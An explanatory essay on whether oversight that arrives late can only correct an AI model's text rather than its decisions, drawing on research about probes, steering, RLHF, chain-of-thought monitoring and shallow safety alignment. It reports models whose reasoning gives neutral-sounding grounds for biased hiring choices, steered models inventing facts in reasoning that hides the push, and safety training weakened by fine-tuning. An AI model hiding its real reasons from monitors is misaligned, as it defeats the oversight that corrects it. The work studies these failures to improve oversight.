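# Whether oversight that intervenes too late can only produce surface corrections

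## The claim and how to test it

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Overseers often see only the text the system writes, and they often see it after the system has settled on a recommendation. Suppose a company uses an assistant built on a language model to rank two job applicants. The assistant puts the younger applicant first and adds that the older one would struggle to learn new software. An editor deletes that remark but leaves the ranking unchanged. The older applicant still loses the interview, and people who read the edited version can no longer see the reason.

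Another assistant might answer a tax question correctly and then insult the person who asked. If the same editor deletes the insult, this time that removes all the harm, because the answer had no other fault. A surface correction, which changes the text but not the decision behind it, is therefore sometimes enough. It falls short when the text describes a bad decision that will be carried out even after the text is changed.

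Real hiring assistants can make the editor's job harder than this, since the prejudiced sentence may never appear. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave commercial and open models résumés that signalled different races and genders. Interview rates differed by up to 12% once the prompts contained realistic detail about the employer, and the models' written reasoning justified the biased choices on neutral-sounding grounds. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely linked to bias in the answer, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

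### The argument in premises

The claim that late oversight can only produce surface corrections rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Before the correction arrives, the system has already formed a decision.
2. The correction acts only on text.
3. The decision does not depend on that text.
4. Therefore, the correction leaves the decision as it was.

Here, "decision" means an internal state of the model that predicts what the model will do and, if altered, changes what it does. Calling this state a decision does not imply that the model is conscious or that it deliberates.

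The argument looks valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. Premise 1 fails if no such state exists when the correction comes, for instance because the assistant works out its ranking only while writing the comparison of the two applicants. Premise 2 fails if the correction changes something besides text, such as the model's internal states or the stored numbers that training adjusts. Premise 3 fails if editing the text changes the ranking, which can easily happen because a language model reads back what it has written. If the editor strikes out the remark about age before the assistant produces its ranking, the ranking may be different. After the ranking is written, the same edit doesn't change it unless someone asks the assistant to rank the applicants again.

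If "late" means "after the decision has formed", then premise 1 is true by definition, and the remaining question is which real interventions are late in that sense. The conclusion is also trivially true if it means only that nobody can undo a past event, so that reading can be set aside. A correction might still replace the decision before it takes effect, or change the tendency that produced it, so that the next pair of applicants is ranked fairly. Either can happen without the other, as when a manager overrules one ranking but the assistant keeps its tendency, or when retraining fixes the tendency but last week's applicant stays rejected.

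One well-documented case of a late correction that changed a decision would refute the claim that late oversight "can only" produce surface corrections. A hundred filters that leave decisions untouched would show that late corrections are often superficial, but not that they must be.

### How a language model writes and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes an internal state for every token in the text so far, in each of its several dozen layers. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. The model uses that state to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer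 text.

The model's internal states come before each token and hold far more information than the token shows. Premise 1 draws on this fact, which means a decision can exist before any visible text expresses it. Experimenters have found such early decisions in some models. But each token becomes an input to everything after it, so text can also cause a decision, and premise 3 has to account for this.

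Training sets the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes those states. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of general text. Midtraining continues this on documents the developer has selected. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Much of the rest is preference training, and the best-known kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of several answers is better and use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they have the first model write many answers and adjust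 its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of the score, developers compare it with a saved earlier copy. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose the earlier copy gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives "yes" 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Researchers can use the same measure to find where training has altered a model's answer, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In a long assessment of two applicants, a warmer tone shifts the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, while a reversed ranking may shift only a couple.

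### Three senses of "late"

A correction can come late within a single response, after the model has started writing and perhaps already made its decision, but before it finishes. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that adjust the choice of each next token from methods that rewrite a complete draft. With the first kind, the rest of the response is still unwritten, and the tokens chosen under the intervention will influence it. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on the particular model and the moment of intervention.

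A correction can also come late in a model's training, after pretraining has given the model most of its knowledge and many of its tendencies. Read literally, premise 2 is false in this case, because post-training changes weights, not text. A defender of the argument has to replace it with the claim that late training changes only the computation that turns a decision into wording. That is a claim about what happens inside models, and it needs its own evidence.

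The correction can also come after the text is finished, as it does with the editor, an output filter (a separate system that blocks or removes text), or a second model that rewrites the first one's answer. This setup nearly guarantees premises 2 and 3, provided that nobody feeds the corrected text back to the model. The argument is strongest in these cases, but also least surprising.

Feeding the text back makes a large difference, and so does how it is fed back. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested six commercial systems in December 2025 with requests for messages that justify digital abuse. When a system complied, the researchers replied in the same conversation that its output was harmful and explained why. The systems acknowledged the criticism. But when the researchers repeated the successful prompts in fresh conversations, on the same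 day and a week later, between 96% and 100% of them succeeded again. This is roughly what we should expect because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, commercial services do not update a model's weights from a user's criticism, so the correction existed only in the text of the original conversation.

Training a model on a corrected answer is different from only correcting the answer, even if the corrected text is identical. In part of Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the model criticises and rewrites its own drafts and is then trained on the rewritten versions. The rewriting happens late in producing one response, but the training happens before all the responses that follow.

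### Four tests of depth

Researchers have several ways to find out whether a correction reached the decision, and each of them can mislead.

The simplest test is to check whether the change persists in situations unlike the one where it was made. Karvonen and Marks did this with instructions against bias. When the prompt held little beyond the résumé, models given these instructions showed almost no bias. When the researchers made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the bias came back with the instructions still in place. They also edited the models' internal states. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they found the directions in those states that tracked race and gender, then moved the states to a neutral midpoint along those directions during each assessment. In the realistic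 settings, this edit typically kept bias under 1% and always below 2.5%.

Carry-over is evidence of depth only if the experimenter measures the decision. A filter that deleted every remark about age from every assessment would carry over perfectly without changing any rankings. Failure to carry over is ambiguous too, because a deep change can also fail to carry over. Laubrock trained a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, on 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a German news text came from a person or an AI. On a sensitivity score where zero is chance, the model reached 2.18 on articles from a different newspaper collection, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On short chat messages it scored −0.58, meaning it tended to get the order backwards. The training had changed how the model reached its judgement, but it now relied on cues that mislead in chats.

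A second test uses a probe to check whether the old decision remains in the model's internal states after the correction. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property from those states, such as whether the assistant will recommend an applicant. Researchers often report its success as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the probe predicts the old decision as well after the correction as before, that suggests the correction changed only the text.

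Reading a decision from a model with a probe only suggests that the model relies on it, because a model may hold information that it does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point about probes in general, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies that disagree on how often probes pick out features that a model relies on. In Laubrock's example, OLMo 2 was poor at judging whether negated statements were true before post-training, with a sensitivity of 0.63, but scored 3.20 after supervised fine-tuning. Probes could read the truth of the statements at or near their maximum both before and after, so a researcher using only probes would have missed a large improvement. A linear probe, the usual kind, may also miss a decision that the model stores in a form no linear classifier can pick up.

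Steering tests whether a model uses the information represented in its internal state. The experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction to that state while the model is working and watches whether behaviour changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a direction for expertise by subtracting the average state for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average state for sentences in which the speaker claims long experience. They then had models assess 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring in 49.6% of cases without steering, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted. In Llama-3-8B, subtraction cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Fuentes and Mueller also report that demographic details shifted the models' internal estimate of a person's expertise in cases where the visible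 answers showed no disparity. Together, these findings illustrate the concern of critics of late correction, that a model's text can show no bias while its internal state can still change a hiring decision.

Steering can show that a state drives behaviour when someone manipulates it, which is weaker than showing that it does so in ordinary use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) adds that an intervention may leave some of the targeted information in place, or may work by disturbing other properties that correlate with the target. A steering attempt that has no effect is even weaker evidence. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for several concepts a reasonable change of prompt stopped the steering from working, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025)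 links success to whether the model represents the behaviour as a consistent direction. Models also sometimes recover from steering. In one demonstration in *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), experimenters asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It drifted to that topic, then returned to the mathematics unprompted.

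The remaining test is to train the model further on something else and see whether the correction survives. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama model on 1,000 examples in a particular style, such as requests for a list, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those in the same style. The effect seemed to depend more on the style's meaning than on its exact wording. Safety that weakens after a thousand examples of formatting looks shallow, but a correction that disappears may still have been deep, because enough training can overwrite anything. A correction may also persist when it is only a habit of phrasing, if the later training didn't affect that habit. The test doesn't apply to an external filter, because training the model doesn't change the filter.

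### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, is a well-known early version of the suspicion that late training changes only the surface. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly what others now call post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from online forums and 250 that they wrote or selected by hand, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

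This supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. If post-training teaches only format, a few examples should be enough, but a few examples might also teach more than format. Laubrock's 2,000 labelled texts changed what a model judged to be true of a text. LIMA's safety results weakly point the same way. Its training set contained 13 examples of harmful or toxic requests, and the trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It had most trouble when the intent was implicit, which takes judgement to recognise, and the 13 examples did not reliably teach that judgement.

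The hypothesis has had a mixed reception since. Lambert calls it wrong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of other tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Developers also now spend a growing share of their computing on this stage. Lambert accepts that lighter training recipes can be described as drawing out what the model learned in pretraining. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, and never measured how much of alignment is superficial.

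The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new capability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so in practice it looks incapable of solving it. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the overall rate to about 17% (0.7⁵). Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps, tested them on chains of two to five, and concluded that this kind of training creates new capabilities even if it adds no new knowledge. Someone who disagrees could accept all of these results and still say that the training sharpened existing skills.

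Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to resolve the ambiguity by defining the hypothesis in terms of program length. They measure the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task, and they take the hypothesis to claim that pretraining makes this program short for many hard tasks. For the pretrained OLMo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, reached 72.2% on a test of school mathematics, where the pretrained models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. This result supports the hypothesis as they define it, but a short program can still have large effects. For example, an instruction to reject every applicant over fifty fits in far fewer than 4,358 bits.

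Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from, which leaves a gap between it and the argument about late correction. A late correction could add no knowledge and still change a decision, by changing which knowledge the model acts on. Laubrock's experiments bear on this most directly, and they partially support the hypothesis. From the middle layers onward, the difference that fine-tuning made to judgements of negated statements was mainly at the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer, and the model's reading of the statement itself could stay as it was. The result was different in lower layers. Copying the fine-tuned OLMo 2's internal states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 was enough to transfer 82% of the repair, though in three other models the figure peaked at between 19% and 45%. This is hard to reconcile with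 the view, summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), that fine-tuning mostly shifts stylistic tokens and acts in the final layers.

Changing a model below the surface doesn't guarantee improvement either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that alignment training moved models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds. In this case, training late in a model's development did reach the internal states behind a hiring decision, but it made the decision worse for disabled applicants.

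## Decisions that form before the written reasoning

Premise 1 holds that the system has already formed a decision when the correction arrives. Many current models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and an overseer who reads it hopes to catch a bad decision while the model is still making it. If the hiring assistant has settled its ranking before it starts to compare the two applicants, even a quick editor is too late. In experiments published in 2026, researchers predicted some of a model's choices before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Other choices formed only as the model wrote, and later text overturned some of the early ones.

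### Tool calls that a probe can predict in advance

The boldest evidence concerns a yes-or-no choice: whether a model calls a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service, or replies without one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models trained to reason at length before answering. They used two sets of requests. In When2Call, each request comes with a list of tools, which may be empty, and the right move may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other set, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple solvable requests with requests that none of the available tools fits.

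The researchers let each model respond normally, noted whether it called a tool, and trained linear probes to predict that choice from its internal states at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Before the model had written anything, the best probes scored an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases. The score then fell to a low about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly perfect by the end.

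Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces as a way of checking. A more mundane possibility is that the state at an early reasoning token mostly helps produce the next few words, so the choice is still present but harder to detect there. In more than 80% of cases, the prediction from before the reasoning agreed with the one from the end, which almost always matched what the model did. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the choice or the early probe was wrong.

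To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, the researchers took the difference between the model's average states before "tool" and "no tool" responses and used it to steer the model. They added it to induce tool calls and subtracted it to prevent them, each on 100 held-out requests where the model would otherwise have done the opposite. At the strongest setting, steering reversed the following shares of choices.

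| Model and requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a control direction of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, reversed no choices in either model on either set. The flips therefore don't result from just any disturbance to a model's internal states.

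One request was to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the playback volume. Before any reasoning, the probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it again wrote in its reasoning that the tool only changes the volume, but continued, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and made the call. A reader of that reasoning would see a poor inference, but no sign that the experimenters had pushed the model towards it.

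This was typical of induced calls. Two other language models judged how steered responses differed from unsteered ones, sorting the differences into six categories. The judges agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They attributed 53 of these to invented facts, parameter values or user wishes, and the other five to reasoning that acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Preventing a call more often produced hedging. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning as it had without steering, much of it about whether the city's name needed a state after it, and ended with a request for more information.

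These flips don't quite show that the choice was settled before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their direction from states that precede the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its writing. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-4B was less steerable, and the strongest setting induced calls in 29% of When2Call requests instead of 62%. If the choice had already been made, removing the reasoning should not have halved the effect. Perhaps steering just had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned, but in that case the choice could still be influenced during the reasoning.

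### Early answers that later text can overturn

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers to questions instead of early actions. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. These models had been tuned to follow instructions but not trained as reasoning models, so they reasoned because they were prompted to. They answered questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social act is acceptable, whether a claim about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion fits a short logical puzzle.

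The probe used the model's state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. In separate tests, for each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly, changed its reasoning, and had it answer again. In one version they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

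| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the larger Gemma model from 65.4% to 89.6%, and that of the largest Qwen model from 78.4% to 88.6%. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models compute the answer during the reasoning. This fits the larger models well but the smaller Gemma model less well, since reasoning did not improve its accuracy and the probe still scored only 0.688.

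In the third column, however, deleting the reasoning rarely changed an answer, even on the logic puzzles. This shows that the model didn't need the reasoning for most of its answers, but not that it had those answers beforehand. A model can also compute an answer only when it reaches the words "the best answer is", without using the reasoning that came before.

The anachronism results matter most for the argument about late correction. Probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and deleting the reasoning seldom changed it. Yet a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them. So premise 1 can be true while premise 3, that the decision does not depend on the text, is false. An editor who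 changed the reasoning in time would often have changed the answer, even though the decision came first.

This gives an overseer only limited reassurance. The experiments only tested changes from correct answers to wrong ones, so they don't show how often sound reasoning would correct a wrong answer. Judgements of social acceptability also changed much less often than judgements about anachronisms.

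Steering also worked on these models. Pushing the internal state along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than pushing it equally far in a random direction at right angles to it. The random pushes still had a sizeable effect, which levelled off at around half of all answers reversed, the rate that guessing would produce on a two-way question. In one steered response, the model asserted that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In another, it correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

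Cox and colleagues take cases like the limes as evidence that the direction can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. They concede that their steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer and may have influenced that token directly. Many of the flipped responses were also confused, which looks more like damage from the steering than a redirected decision. The researchers rechecked the labels on 200 randomly chosen flipped responses, and the first round of labeling had put 108 of them in the category where the reasoning contains a false premise and the conclusion still doesn't follow.

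The one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, behaved differently. The probe's AUC passed 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering flipped hardly more answers than the random directions did. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on what it writes. They may be right, but failed steering is weak evidence, especially for this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. Their steering did change the choices of two other reasoning models.

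### Decisions that form during the reasoning

The clearest case of a decision forming late is a model's choice of when to speak. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a conversation among several people and decide whether to intervene, for example to correct a false claim, or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe of the model's internal state predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, only slightly better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

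Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. In that version, the same kind of probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the words alone. The method can therefore detect a decision at that position when the model is about to state one.

They then tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking. Without usable reasoning, this model tends to intervene almost every time, so much of the apparent dependence on the argument is dependence on having any reasoning at all. The 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two figures is the better estimate of what the first half of the real reasoning contributed.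 That effect is modest, though far too large to be chance.

The headline numbers make the result look broader than it is. The main probes used reconstructed contexts of only three lines. On complete conversations, the probes found a modest early signal of the decision beyond what could be predicted from the words, but the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning. The intermediate measurements come from 196 examples and four positions.

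How early a decision forms may depend largely on how hard the question is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers tracked each answer in three ways. They trained probes to predict it from the model's internal states up to a given point, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

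On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from near the start of the reasoning, long before the monitoring model could find a conclusion in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe read its answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

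The gap is the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy grew during the reasoning. When it is near zero, the written reasoning reveals the answer about as fast as the probe can read it. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on the hard questions of GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the same MMLU questions became readable later, which fits the idea that a model decides early when it can already recall the answer.

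Some of the visible hesitation does accompany a real change. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. The reasoning then turned to how Python 3 differs, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation 0.045 times per step in ordinary MMLU responses, compared with 0.020 in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. This difference of roughly two to one is too small to support the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The researchers also did not find that shifts in the probe's prediction consistently came before or after changes of mind in the text.

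An early forced answer shows only that the model could already give that answer. The model may still be open to correction, as the altered reasoning about anachronisms demonstrated. The MMLU results do establish that most of the later text was unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

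If models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, they should also be able to settle a wider range of questions early.

### Whether the probe has found a decision

All of this evidence relies on probes, and a probe can succeed without detecting a decision. Before the reasoning starts, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools. If the state merely encodes that the list is empty, a probe can predict "no tool call" before the model has decided anything. Similarly, a probe can predict a tool call if the state merely encodes that the request obviously matches a tool.

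A text baseline addresses this worry. The researcher trains a second classifier on only the words of the prompt, not the model's states, and compares its score with the probe's. Without their baseline of 0.631, Mendi and Bent could easily have mistaken a probe score of 0.664 for an early sign of a decision. They found that a probe could also score well by telling apart two sources of data, because many of the examples that called for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, while those that called for speech came from specially written scenarios. They therefore tested the probe within one type of scenario at a time. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text baseline, so it is unclear how much of their early AUC comes from clues in the prompt. The answer matters for the claim that the decision exists before the reasoning, but not for their steering results.

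Text baselines have their own weakness. The usual kind, including the one in *Why2Speak*, weighs individual words, so it can't detect that a volume control won't play a song. A model's internal state might represent the fact that no tool fits the request. A probe that picked this up would easily beat the baseline, but it would have found an understanding of the prompt rather than a choice about what to do. A more capable reader creates the opposite problem. If a model's choices follow predictably from its prompts, a good enough reader will predict them whether or not the model has decided anything yet. So a baseline can show that a probe adds nothing to the text, but when the probe does add something, the baseline can't show what it is.

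Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has an internal feature meaning "my answer is A". They think it more likely that the directions their probes use track general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which determine the answer once they are active for a particular question. An active concept of this kind can count as a decision if a decision is any state that predicts the choice and changes it when altered, but this is much less than people usually mean by having made up one's mind.

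Randomness also limits how settled a choice can be before the first token. Developers normally let models pick tokens with some randomness, as Cox and colleagues did in their experiments. Two runs of the same prompt then start from the same internal state, because the random choices haven't begun. If one run ends in a tool call and the other doesn't, the starting state can't have determined the outcome. At most it made one outcome more likely, perhaps much more likely. For many requests the leaning may be so strong that the distinction hardly matters, but in close cases, which are often the ones an overseer cares about, the generated text still affects the outcome.

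A probe can also mislead once the model is writing, because the model's state just before a name has to carry whatever is needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to read a decision may therefore be reading the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two with puzzles that have several named candidates. They took correct solutions in which the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate before it first named the right one, and examined the model's state one token before the wrong name. They trained one probe on these states to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

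In the same puzzles, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. To check that the probe was sensitive enough, Han and colleagues planted artificial answer signals in the states, and the probe detected them even at a tenth of full strength. They also report the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where probes read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

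This objection doesn't apply to a probe that succeeds before the reasoning, when many words still come before the answer. It applies directly to the jump to 0.976 in *Why2Speak*, because at the end of the reasoning the decision is about to appear. Mendi and Bent warn that a state at that point already contains the explanation the model has just written. Their flat readings through the first three-quarters of the reasoning avoid this problem, but a decision could have been present in Qwen3-8B before a linear probe at a single position could detect it. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes applied to one token at a time performed near chance on their models' reasoning, while probes that pooled information from many tokens worked well.

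Even a signal that passes every check of this kind may do nothing. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. The probe scored an AUC of 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. When the researchers steered the model away from the "error" direction, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points. Choosing among several solutions by their probe scores worked worse than a majority vote, and asking the model to revise the solutions the probe had flagged did not help. Copying internal states from correct solutions into new attempts also failed, and one version reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero.

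Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. The comparison may be too strong, since copied states can disrupt a computation just by being inconsistent with the states around them. But it still shows why the steering experiments on tool calls and answers are stronger evidence than the AUC figures. A high AUC before the reasoning could reflect a finished decision, a leaning, or a by-product that the model never uses.

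### Steering at different moments

If a model's choices become harder to change as it writes, the same intervention should have less effect the later it comes. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tested this for one choice, whether to reason through a problem or answer straight away. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared prompts that ask for reasoning with prompts that ask for only an answer, found features associated with reasoning, and then activated those features artificially.

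Llama-3.1-8B got 24.5% of school mathematics problems right when told to answer directly. When the researchers activated a single feature at the first token only, it got 73.3% right, not far below the 79.3% it reached when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the most likely first tokens were originally numbers and a dollar sign, but activating the feature made "Let" the most likely, as in the start of an explanation.

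He and colleagues then intervened on only one token and varied which one. Earlier interventions consistently worked better. With a single feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first token and soon nearly vanished. With ten features at once, it faded more gradually. They suggest that an early intervention leaves room for the intermediate steps of a solution, whereas a late one may come when the model has "effectively committed to" an answer.

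The paper also mentions a more mundane explanation for part of the decline. Some direct answers end after about three tokens, which leaves a later intervention little or nothing to change. The experiment is also limited to how the model responds, since the intervention pushes it towards reasoning rather than towards a particular answer. Still, it shows that once a model has started on a short answer, an intervention can be too late by the second token.

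The way the early push works is also evidence that the text does more than record earlier decisions. The researchers changed the internal state only once, and the model produced everything after that by continuing its own text. An opening of "Let" leads to a worked solution, while an opening of "16" leads to a bare number. An overseer who could change that first word might get much of the same effect without access to the model's internal states, though He and colleagues did not try it.

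## Where RLHF changes a response

Preference training such as RLHF intervenes late, since it follows pretraining and scores a response only after the model has finished writing it. If late corrections could only be superficial, the effects of safety training should be superficial too, and a well-known measurement seemed to show that they were. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained base models. It measured the KL divergence between the two versions at each token of the same harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The versions differed far more over the first few tokens than over the rest, a pattern the researchers named shallow safety alignment.

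Beginning a response with the opening words of a refusal is usually enough to prevent a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1% of the harmful requests tested. Forcing the base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training only has to teach it to start one.

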